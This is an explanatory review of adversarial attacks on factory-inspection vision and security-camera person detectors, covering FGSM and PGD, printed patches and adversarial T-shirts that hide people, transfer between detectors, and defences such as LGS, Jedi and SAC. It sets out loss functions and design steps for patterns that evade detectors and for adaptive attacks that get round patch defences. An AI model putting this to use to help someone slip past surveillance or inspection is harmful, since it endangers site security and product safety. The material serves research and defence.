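# Adversarial examples in factory inspection and security-camera vision: attacks, detection and defence

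## How inspection systems and security cameras can be fooled

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, or an ordinary scene in which someone carries a printed pattern. The problem affects most uses of image recognition, including two that run unattended for long stretches. These are automated optical inspection (AOI), in which cameras and software check products for defects on a production line, and person detection, in which software picks out people in security footage. A successful attack can send a faulty circuit board to a customer, send a good one to scrap, or let someone walk past a security camera without setting off the alarm.

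### From the conveyor to the reject bin

*Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a common inspection sequence, though production lines vary. The product travels along a conveyor and a camera photographs it. Software at a decision station then checks the image for defects, and the results go to quality control.

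Chung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DVQI*, describe an inspection system that their company, DarwinAI, installed at an electronics manufacturer. An engineer first loads a "golden board", a circuit board without defects. One neural network draws a box around every component on it, and the system stores a profile of each. When a production board arrives, a second network compares each component with its golden counterpart to check that it is present, sits straight, is the right part and has the correct polarity. A screen then shows the suspected defects to an operator, who can overrule the software, and the corrections feed back into training.

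That second network is a defect classifier, an inspection model that learns from labelled images of good and defective products. DarwinAI had about half a million annotated components to train on. Many factories have far fewer, because defects are scarce on a well-run line and labelling them is slow. They can use an anomaly detector instead, which trains mainly on good products and scores each new image by how far it departs from them. The factory rejects any product that scores above a chosen threshold. To fool a defect classifier, an attacker has to alter an image so that it crosses the learned boundary between "good" and "defective". Getting a scratched product past an anomaly detector requires bringing its score down into the ordinary range.

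Inspection systems make two kinds of error. An escape is a defective product that passes as good, and a false reject is a good product rejected as defective. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which Chung and colleagues use for a good component flagged as bad, but Alzarooni and colleagues use in one passage for a defective item classed as good.

A false reject immediately takes up an operator's time and leads to rework or sometimes a scrapped board, while an escape does no harm until the product is in use, when it can lead to a liability claim or an injury. In DarwinAI's own tests, the system had a false reject rate of 1.7% and an escape rate of 3.7%. Over one month at the customer's plant, it inspected 5.7 million components on 9,218 boards and caught 473 defective boards, with a false reject rate of 0.11%. If that rate applies per component, as it seems to, the system raised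 about 6,300 false alarms, or about two for every three boards. Chung and colleagues give no escape rate for that month, which is unsurprising because the operator sees every false reject on the screen but nobody at the line sees an escape. An attack that causes escapes can go unnoticed for the same reason.

### From the frame to the alarm

A person detector draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) uses a printed patch to attack one such detector, YOLOv2, which makes all its predictions in a single pass. YOLOv2 divides the frame into a grid of 32 × 32 pixel cells and predicts five boxes per cell, so a 416 × 416 pixel frame yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each prediction consists of a position, a width and height, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box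 contains any object) and a score for each class of object, including "person".

Software then discards every candidate that scores below a threshold and merges those that overlap. If a person's box remains in an area that should be empty, the alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more people but also raises more false alarms; Thys and colleagues used 0.4. The attacker only has to get the intruder's score below the threshold, and doesn't need to make the detector mistake the intruder for another object.

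### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". (Later printed patterns are anything but small, which is why the definition at the head of this section leaves size out.) Their fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, produces one in a single step:

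x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, θ stands for the model's parameters, and y is the correct answer. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Each entry in the gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss would rise if one pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount, whichever raises the loss.

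Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a stronger method that repeats the step, projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size. After each step, the projection Π moves the image to the nearest permitted one. Usually, an image is permitted if no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss, by descending on the negative of the loss. FGSM amounts to PGD with one step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and does not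 prove the conjecture, but it largely explains why PGD became a common benchmark.

A linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows how changes too small to notice can matter. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and let the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. An attacker changes every pixel by 2/255, two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, and chooses the direction for each pixel by the sign of its weight. All 10,000 changes now push the score the same way, and the total shift is

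10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. If the weights were all equal in size, the typical shift would be about 0.008, a hundredth of the adversarial shift.

Suppose the sum is the raw score, s, for a person in a camera frame, and the detector converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A raw score of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.5 the software draws a box around the person. If an attack lowers the raw score by 0.78, to −0.18, the confidence falls to 0.46 and the box disappears, even though every pixel has changed by less than one per cent of the brightness range. The same attack would lower a confidence of 0.9 only to 0.80, and the person would still be detected. To hide that person, the attacker would have to change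 each pixel by about 6/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks fail for this reason, that they are too nearly linear. The method is exact for a model that is linear in its inputs. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation has held up less well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more departures from linearity along the line from an image to its FGSM version than in random directions, the opposite of what the theory requires. The worked example correctly shows how small changes accumulate, but it does not settle why deep networks are vulnerable.

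### What the attacker must know, and what the attacker must reach

Both formulas use the gradient, which an attacker can calculate only with access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the outputs. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A burglar, however, usually cannot submit even a hundred test images to a warehouse's alarm system. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds a substitute model, makes a white-box attack on it, and hopes the attack also works on the real one.

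Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker knows less about the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images to help it resist them, a defence known as adversarial training. The network was 46% accurate against white-box PGD and 64% accurate against black-box transfer attacks.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of both the model and its defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing a defence. It also recommends that testers count the model as fooled on an image if any of their attacks succeeds on it. For example, if two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 0% by this method, but 50% if testers report only the better attack.

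In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although the developers of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, so no standard test can settle whether a defence works. The same is true of an attack check, a separate test that flags manipulated inputs, whether it examines the image itself or an explanation map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the output.

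A digital attack alters the image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker must control the image file or the network that carries it from the camera to the model. Changes of 2/255 to pixel values are made this way. In a factory, an attacker with this access may also have simpler options, such as changing the inspection result instead of the image.

A physical attack alters what the camera photographs. On a production line, the attacker has to get to the product before it reaches the camera, at a supplier's factory or at an earlier station. An attacker trying to fool a security camera needs no access to the system and controls only what appears in front of the camera. A person can hold up an adversarial patch, a bounded pattern that makes a model fail when it is in view, or wear adversarial clothing, which carries such a pattern over most of the body.

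This easy access comes with a harder design problem. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists the obstacles: printers lose fine detail, light and lenses vary, cloth and bodies bend, people turn and walk, and several cameras may cover the same spot from different angles. Barely visible changes do not survive these conditions, so physical patterns are usually bold, and a guard who is watching can see them. NIST adds that object detectors are harder to evade than image classifiers, because the attack has to succeed in multiple boxes at different scales. The worked example simplified this by using a single score.

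### How researchers keep score

Testers decide whether a detector has found a person by comparing its box with one drawn by a human annotator. They measure the overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The benchmark code published with the *INRIA Pedestrian Detector* accepts a detection if this figure exceeds 0.5. This is stricter than it sounds, because a box of exactly the right size fails with a score of 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

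Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the people it finds. A higher threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds in one number. A higher AP is better, and an attack that hides people lowers it. A working camera uses only one threshold, so Thys and colleagues also reported recall at their threshold of 0.4, which they interpreted as the share of a surveillance system's alarms that still go off.

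Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack achieves its aim. It needs the most care of the measures because both the aim and the set of images vary between papers. Suppose a detector misses 10 people out of 100 without an attack and 60 with one. The ASR is 60% if the testers count all the misses, but 56% (50 out of 90) if they leave out the 10 people the detector missed without the attack.

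The usual measure for anomaly detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An attack can push AUROC below 0.5, which means defective products tend to look more normal to the detector than good ones. *Multi-AD* (2026) distinguishes image-level AUROC, which measures how well a model detects that an image contains a defect, from pixel-level AUROC, which measures how well it locates the defect. Both depend only on how the scores rank, so an attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged, but defective products would start to pass inspection as their scores fell below the factory's fixed threshold.

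INRIA Person, a public dataset that recurs in this research, contains images of upright people. dbcollection's *INRIA Pedestrian* lists 614 entries for training and 288 for testing. Thys and colleagues chose the dataset because its full-length pedestrians resemble what a surveillance camera records. Larger datasets such as MS COCO label even a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place to put a patch.

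The counterpart for inspection is MVTec AD, which Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues introduced in *MVTec AD* (2019). It has 5,354 images of ten kinds of object, such as screws and capsules, and five textures, such as leather and tile. All the training images show good products. In July 2026, *SwinAD* still listed it among the most widely used benchmarks, along with the harder VisA and Real-IAD. According to *MIAD* (2022), its test set has 467 good and 1,258 defective images, so 73% of the test products are defective. On the circuit-board line that Chung and colleagues described, the system flagged about 5% of the boards as defective. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of defective products, but precision does. The false-alarm rate on MVTec AD is also measured on only about 31 good images per category.

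## Printed patterns that hide people, 2019–2020

Researchers who wanted to hide a physical object from a detector began with stop signs, which are all octagonal, mostly red and usually at the side of a road. The first attempts used signs altered to mislead an image classifier, and they failed. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected these signs about as easily as ordinary ones. (Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.) An attack aimed at detectors did better. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), YOLOv2 missed a stop sign under a printed poster in 202 of 236 frames indoors (86%) and 156 of 215 outdoors (73%).

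People seemed harder to hide than signs. Thys and colleagues pointed out that people vary in size, skin colour, clothing and pose, appear against many different backgrounds, and look different from the front and back. They also have no fixed spot for a pattern. Wu, Lim and colleagues noted in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that a poster can cover a whole sign, whereas a pattern on a shirt leaves the face, hands and legs visible. For both signs and people, the pattern has to lower the score of every overlapping candidate box, because the software otherwise keeps the remaining box with the highest score.

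Thys and colleagues believed they were the first to try this on people, but another group had done something similar in 2018. Yang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Building Towards "Invisible Cloak"*, had a person hold up a laptop with an adversarial pattern on its screen. Tiny YOLO, a small and fast version of YOLO, found the person in every photo without a pattern but in only 28% of the photos with the laptop. The paper reports no test with a blank screen, though a plain white square pasted into similar photos made no difference. Yang and colleagues expected printing to distort the colours and left printed patterns for later work.

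### A square of cardboard

Thys and colleagues did print their pattern, on a board of about 40 cm × 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. To design it, they ran YOLOv2 over photographs from INRIA and pasted a digital copy of the patch onto each person the detector found. They then adjusted the colours of the patch step by step, leaving the detector itself unchanged, to reduce a loss with three parts:

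L = L_obj + β · L_tv + α · L_nps

FGSM and PGD alter one image at a time, but a single printed pattern has to work on many people, including people who are not in the training photographs.

The first part, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image, and reducing it is what hides the person. The other two parts make the pattern fit to print and film, and the constants α and β set how much they count. L_tv, the total variation, measures smoothness:

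L_tv = Σ √[ (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ]

Here p_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. The sum is small when neighbouring pixels are alike, so it favours gradual changes of colour over speckle. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each pixel to the nearest colour in a set that an ordinary printer can produce:

L_nps = Σ min |p − c|, with the minimum over all printable colours c

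The software randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise before pasting it in, to allow for changing light and a tilted board. This method, known as expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss over many variations. It prepares the pattern only for the variations it includes, which in this case covered a tilted board but not a person turning away from the camera.

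The team made one patch to reduce the objectness score, another to reduce the score for the class "person", and a third to reduce the product of the two. They tested each on INRIA's test images, again with random transformations, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at the threshold of 0.4. A patch of random noise served as the control.

| Patch | Recall on INRIA |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
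| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Reduces the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Reduces the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Reduces objectness | 26.5% |

The 100% is true by construction, because YOLOv2's own detections were used as the reference boxes. The other figures therefore show what share of those detections survived, and they exclude anyone YOLOv2 missed in the original photographs. The noise patch shows that a square over the torso lowers the figure by about 13 percentage points whatever is printed on it. The best patch lowered it by a further 61 points, which is the fairer measure of the design's effect.

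Patches trained to reduce the "person" score did little better than noise. They tended to make the detector assign the person to another class. One patch, trained to reduce the product of both scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to fail on detectors whose training data had no teddy bears. When the best patch failed, it was usually away from the centre of the body, where the training procedure had always placed it.

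All these figures come from photographs into which software had pasted the patches, and the 26.5% is for one detector. For the physical test, the team filmed people holding a printed cardboard copy and judged that it seemed to "work quite well" if held in the right position. They published the footage but no figure comparable to the 26.5%, and no count of frames, distances or failures. The patch works only when it faces the camera, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Researchers hack AI video analytics with color printout*, a trade-press article for which Van Ranst gave an interview.

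### From cardboard to cloth

Thys and colleagues suggested that a good simulation of clothing would make it possible to put the pattern on a T-shirt. Two groups released attempts at this in October 2019 and presented them at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. One was by Wu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Facebook. The other, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), concentrated on wrinkles.

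To find out how a shirt moves, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on one and filmed people walking in it. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame and matched them between frames, which showed how far each part of the cloth had moved. A thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending, filled in the movement of the pixels between the corners:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

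Here Δ(p) is the displacement of the pixel at position p = (φ, ψ), and p̂ᵢ is the position of the i-th corner. The terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ shift, stretch or shear the whole pattern, while the sum adds local bending around the corners. Xu and colleagues used software to fit the coefficients to the filmed movement, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. They applied these bends to the adversarial pattern during training, along with the usual changes of size and lighting. Instead of using the non-printability score, they measured how colours changed between the screen and a printed shirt and built that change into the training.

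They tested three patterns, each first in software and then on a real shirt. For comparison, they retrained the Thys patch on their own footage and printed it at the same size as their own pattern. The physical test used 24 new videos (928 frames) of people walking indoors and outdoors, including in places that weren't in the training videos. The table gives the ASR, here the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, at a detection threshold of 0.7.

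| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern without bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern with bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Bending the new pattern during training to simulate wrinkles clearly helped. But with or without this step, the pattern kept roughly three-quarters of its digital success once it was on a shirt, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from something else, such as the printing or the camera.

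Tuning an attack only for digital success can make it less effective in the physical world. When Xu and colleagues gave the smoothness term less weight in a side experiment, digital success against YOLOv2 rose from 74% to 82%, but physical success fell from 57% to 51%. They suspected that a real camera does not capture the sharper pattern well.

The 57% figure depends on the detection threshold and counts single frames. At a threshold of 0.7, both detectors found over 97% of people in normal clothes, so the setting was workable, but a person whose score fell only to 0.5 would have counted as hidden. At the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used, the detector would still have found that person. YOLOv2 also detected the wearer in the other 43% of frames, which would have set off an alarm that needs only one detection. Whether the wearer would evade a working system therefore depends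 on how it combines frames.

Xu and colleagues got the 18% by moving the cardboard patch to a material it was never designed for, so the figure doesn't mean that the patch was a failure. A later comparison ranked the two patterns the other way round. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pasted published patterns onto INRIA images and measured AP. The Thys patch brought AP down to 18.6 and the T-shirt pattern only to 54.8, against 96.2 for random noise. The flat images presumably favoured the Thys patch, which was trained on similar ones, just as videos of moving cloth favoured the T-shirt. The Xu and *DePatch* papers also each introduced a new pattern, which did best in that paper's tests.

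### Does a pattern for one detector fool another?

Someone who wants to get past a camera seldom knows which detector it uses. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, a pattern made for one of their two detectors succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. A single pattern trained against both did better, succeeding in 53% of frames against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN when the training gave more weight to whichever detector was harder to fool. Weighting the two equally gave 60% and 32%. However, these patterns were trained on the same detectors they attacked, so the results do not measure success against an unknown detector.

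Wu and colleagues mainly studied how well patches transfer between detectors. They trained patches on 10,000 MS COCO images, pasted them onto people in test images, and tried each patch on several detectors. The table shows the AP for two versions of YOLO and two versions of Faster R-CNN, C4 and FPN, which differ in the image features they use to propose regions.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) |
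|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Made for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| Made for Faster R-CNN (C4) | 37.9 | 57.6 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Made for Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 22.6 | 40.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |

The patch made for YOLOv2 did more damage to both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches made for them. Wu and colleagues concluded that YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN but that the reverse hardly works. Their second claim is too sweeping, since the patch made for the FPN version of Faster R-CNN cut YOLOv2's AP from 63.6 to 22.6. The claim fits the patch made for the C4 version better, as it left YOLOv3 with an AP of 57.6, only 8 points lower than with a plain grey patch.

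The grey patch is as important a comparison here as the noise patch was for Thys and colleagues. It lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN (FPN) by 32 points simply by covering part of the body, more than half of the 61-point drop caused by the YOLOv2 patch. In a supplement, Wu and colleagues tested two of other researchers' patterns designed to fool image classifiers. Against Faster R-CNN, these did no better than plain grey, which again suggests that an attack on a detector needs its own design.

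An attacker may not need an exact copy of the model, though. Wu and colleagues retrained each detector from scratch, giving it the same structure but different internal weights. The YOLOv2 patch worked even better on the retrained YOLOv2, where it cut AP to 7.5, than on the original.

### Posters, sweatshirts and paper dolls

Much of this transfer disappeared in physical tests. Wu and colleagues first took 630 photos of people holding posters at 15 locations. As in the digital tests, the YOLOv2 pattern lowered AP the most, though it lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN (FPN) only slightly. The same poster worked poorly when held upside down, so the detectors were responding to the particular pattern and not to any busy print of that size.

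The clothing test used eight patterned shirts, each photographed 40 times, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors. FCOS, a newer detector, had been the easiest to fool with posters but was quite robust to the shirts.

The sweatshirts looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate, because detectors that found the wearer often drew several fragmentary boxes. AP counts these boxes as errors, but for an intrusion alarm, a box around half a person still counts as a detection. Wu and colleagues therefore listed a box covering less than 50% of the person as a "partial success", separately from cases with no box.

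The two clothing studies reached different results on thin plate splines. Wu and colleagues also tried them and found that they made the pattern worse on both posters and shirts, apparently because the distortions made training harder. The results could both be right, because the experiments differed. Xu and colleagues based their distortions on film of a moving shirt and tested on walking people, while Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling and tested on still photographs.

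To find out why patterns work less well when printed, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by printing 20 photographs of people, laying small printed patches on top and photographing the result. The dolls are quick to make, and their patches stay flat unless someone crumples them. The patches fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often on the dolls than on full-size posters. Wu and colleagues inferred that most of the loss occurs in the camera, through its processing, limited resolution and compression. The T-shirt results support this, because modelling the cloth left the gap about as wide as before. Wu and colleagues reported their digital results only in AP, so the 50% for sweatshirts cannot be compared with a digital figure.

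### Angle, distance and a hand in the way

Only Xu and colleagues measured how success changed with the wearer's position, and they did so only against YOLOv2. Their shirt worked well up to 20 degrees from face-on and up to 4 metres from the camera. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where the body began to hide part of the pattern. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. A camera over a car park or a loading bay films most people from farther away than that. Posture also affected the ASR, which was 63% for a person running on the spot but 32% for one sitting down. Nguyen and colleagues later called the dependence on a frontal view one of the main drawbacks of patches, and it led other researchers to patterns that cover the whole body.

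A hand or a bag in front of the pattern also weakens it. When Cheng and colleagues simulated the loss of a tenth of the Thys patch, the detector's average precision (AP) rose from 18.6 to 51.5. It reached 74.7 when three-tenths was missing. They argued that training makes the parts of such a pattern depend on one another, so damage to one part disables the rest.

The detectors in these studies date from 2019 or earlier, and Faster R-CNN from 2015, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the patterns would work on newer models. Research on hiding people from detectors has continued, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still describes lighting, viewing distance and changes of pose as obstacles that existing attack methods handle poorly. None of the three groups tested its pattern on a detector trained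 to resist patches, or on a system that first checks its input for attacks.

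## The first defences for person detectors, 2018–2024

Most early defences rely on some way in which an adversarial patch differs from the rest of the image. Patches tend to contain a lot of fine detail and to produce unusually strong signals inside the network, and they cover only a small part of the frame. A defence can use these properties to clean the image before the detector processes it, to limit the signals inside the network, or to prove that a small patch cannot hide certain objects.

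The original results come from tests with the detectors and attacks of the time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, later got past nine defences with one outfit. The original papers on several of these defences had not tested them on people.

### Darkening the sharpest detail

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, noticed that a patch packs a great deal of sharp detail into one spot. Their method, LGS, measures how abruptly brightness changes at each pixel x:

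‖∇x‖ = √[ (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² ]

Here a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. (This gradient describes the image itself. The one in FGSM describes the model's loss.) LGS rescales the result so that the flattest point in the image gets 0 and the sharpest gets 1, and calls the rescaled value g. It then cuts the image into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and sets g to 0 in every block where the average is 0.1 or less, which protects isolated edges. Finally, it darkens what is left:

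x′ = x · (1 − λg), with λg capped at 1

At the strongest setting, λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on the image classifier Inception v3, using 50,000 labelled photographs from the ImageNet validation set. The test did not involve an object detector or finding people. The LaVAN attack, with a patch covering about 2% of the image, cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS raised it to 70.9%. On images without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

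They also tried an adaptive attack using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence normally to get the model's output, but calculates the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. Over 1,000 images, this attack succeeded 88% of the time against the undefended classifier and 18% against LGS.

### Looking for disorder

Sharp detail also appears in foliage, brickwork and striped shirts. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, looked instead for regions whose pixels are hard to predict. They measured this with Shannon entropy:

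H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness level k. A plain grey window has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is half black and half white has 1 bit. The maximum is 8 bits, when the pixels are spread evenly over all 256 levels.

Tarchoun and colleagues compared patches from several attack papers with random crops from ordinary photographs and found that the patches' mean entropy was at least about 30% higher. They also tracked a patch during training. It started as a uniform square, but its entropy soon passed that of natural images and approached that of random noise.

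The two ranges still overlap, so a high entropy alone does not prove that a region is a patch. Jedi first slides a window across the image to make a map of local entropy, and keeps only the regions above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are computed from the entropy of clean images. The weight w₁ sets how conservative the system is, and w₂ adapts the threshold to the current picture, because a busy street needs a different threshold from a clear sky. Jedi then discards scattered regions, which are usually the edges of ordinary objects.

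What remains may cover only parts of the patch. A small network called an autoencoder, trained on examples of likely patch shapes and positions, expands these fragments into a mask of the whole patch. Jedi then paints over the masked area from the edge inwards, using weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. The repair only has to remove the pattern, not look convincing. The same procedure can also detect attacks. In the version that *SpaNN* (2025) describes, the model processes both the original and the repaired image, and the system reports an attack if the outputs differ.

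Tarchoun and colleagues tested Jedi on person detection, using a YOLO detector with INRIA's outdoor photographs and CASIA's indoor images. They attacked the detector with the Thys patch and with a "naturalistic" patch, which another group had made with an image-generating network to resemble ordinary pictures. They reported that Jedi reversed up to 94% of successful attacks overall and up to 76% of those with naturalistic patches.

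Jedi was less consistent at locating patches. Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as found if its intersection over union with the mask was above 0.5. By this measure, Jedi found 93% of the Thys patches on CASIA but only 39% of the naturalistic patches on INRIA, where LGS found 73%. Their headline average of 90% matches the mean of the other three results in the comparison, but including the 39% lowers the mean to 78%. A repair can still work when the mask is poor, because a patch may fail once part of it is removed, as Cheng and colleagues later found with the Thys patch.

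Tarchoun and colleagues limited the patch's entropy during training in their adaptive attack. The resulting patches evaded Jedi but lost much of their effect on the model. An attacker with a larger surface to cover would presumably need less detail in each part of it.

### Learning what a patch looks like

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, replaced hand-made rules with a network that learns to recognise patches. They attacked a detector to produce 55,000 images with patches, then trained the network to mark the patch's pixels. In a second stage, they trained it further on patches designed to fool the network itself. This stage does not involve the object detector, so the same network can protect different models.

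The network's mask may still have holes or stray pixels. The "complete" step of the method (SAC) relies on patches often being square. It compares every possible square of several sizes with the mask and counts the pixels where the two differ. If they differ on no more than a fraction γ of the square's area, SAC blacks out the whole square. It starts with γ = 0.1 and raises γ only if no square qualifies.

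For example, with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels and γ = 0.1, the mask may be wrong on up to 1,000 pixels. If the network misses 600 pixels of the patch and wrongly marks 300 outside it, the mask is wrong on 900 pixels, so the true square qualifies and SAC removes all of it. This removal is proven only if the first mask is within the error limit. There is no guarantee that the network will produce such a mask, or that the detector will find the person once the patch is gone.

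Liu and colleagues tested SAC with Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images from MS COCO and 1,000 from xView, a set of aerial and satellite images. They placed square patches at random positions and trained a separate patch for each image with 200 steps of PGD. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over all object classes, on COCO with patches of 100 × 100 pixels.

| Defence | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
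|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

LGS did well here until the attack took it into account, when its benefit fell to 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues used the same BPDA technique as Naseer and colleagues, so the technique doesn't explain the contrast with the earlier 18% success rate. The reason may be that the earlier attack had to produce a particular wrong label, whereas this one could damage the detections in any way. JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail, lost most of its benefit too.

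SAC lost only one point. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the adaptive attack and reported the strongest, which makes this a more serious test than most. Most of the resistance came from the second stage of training. Without that stage and the completion step, the network reached only 18.7 under the adaptive attack. The second stage raised this to 40.5, and completion added the last 3.5 points. However, no patch in these tests was larger than the largest square the completion step considers.

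The scores are also weak evidence about attacks that hide people. COCO contains many people, but the results average over 80 kinds of object, and most patches would not have been on a person's body. For a physical test, Liu and colleagues used 138 photographs from APRICOT, a dataset of printed patches meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there. With the defence, the attack success rate fell from 8.0% to 2.2%, or from 11 photographs to 3.

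NAPGuard (2024) is similar to SAC, but according to Zhang and colleagues it trains a model to draw a box around the patch rather than mark individual pixels. NAP stands for naturalistic adversarial patches, the type that Jedi had trouble locating on INRIA.

Attackers can also target a model trained to detect attacks. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) presents small patches designed to evade a patch-detection network by matching the texture of their surroundings.

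### Limiting signals inside the network

Even a patch that looks harmless may produce unusual values inside the model. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called a feature vector. The vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. These vectors are usually longer where there is a patch, so feature norm clipping (FNC), introduced in 2021, sets an upper limit on their length throughout the network.

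Suppose each feature vector has two entries, the first evidence for a person and the second evidence against. Later layers score each position by subtracting the second entry from the first, then add up the scores. An ordinary part of the body gives (4, 3), which has a norm of 5 and a score of +1. The patch gives (7, 24), which has a norm of 25 and a score of −17. If a person takes up ten positions and the patch covers one, the total is 9 − 17 = −8, and the detector misses the person.

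With the limit set at 5, the ordinary vectors stay as they are, but the patch's vector shrinks to a fifth of its length, (1.4, 4.8), and contributes only −3.4. The total rises to 5.6, and the detector finds the person again. If the patch covers three positions, though, the total is 7 − 10.2 = −3.2 even with clipping. Real networks have hundreds of entries per vector and are far less tidy, but Zhang and colleagues later found that FNC's benefit does vanish as a patch grows.

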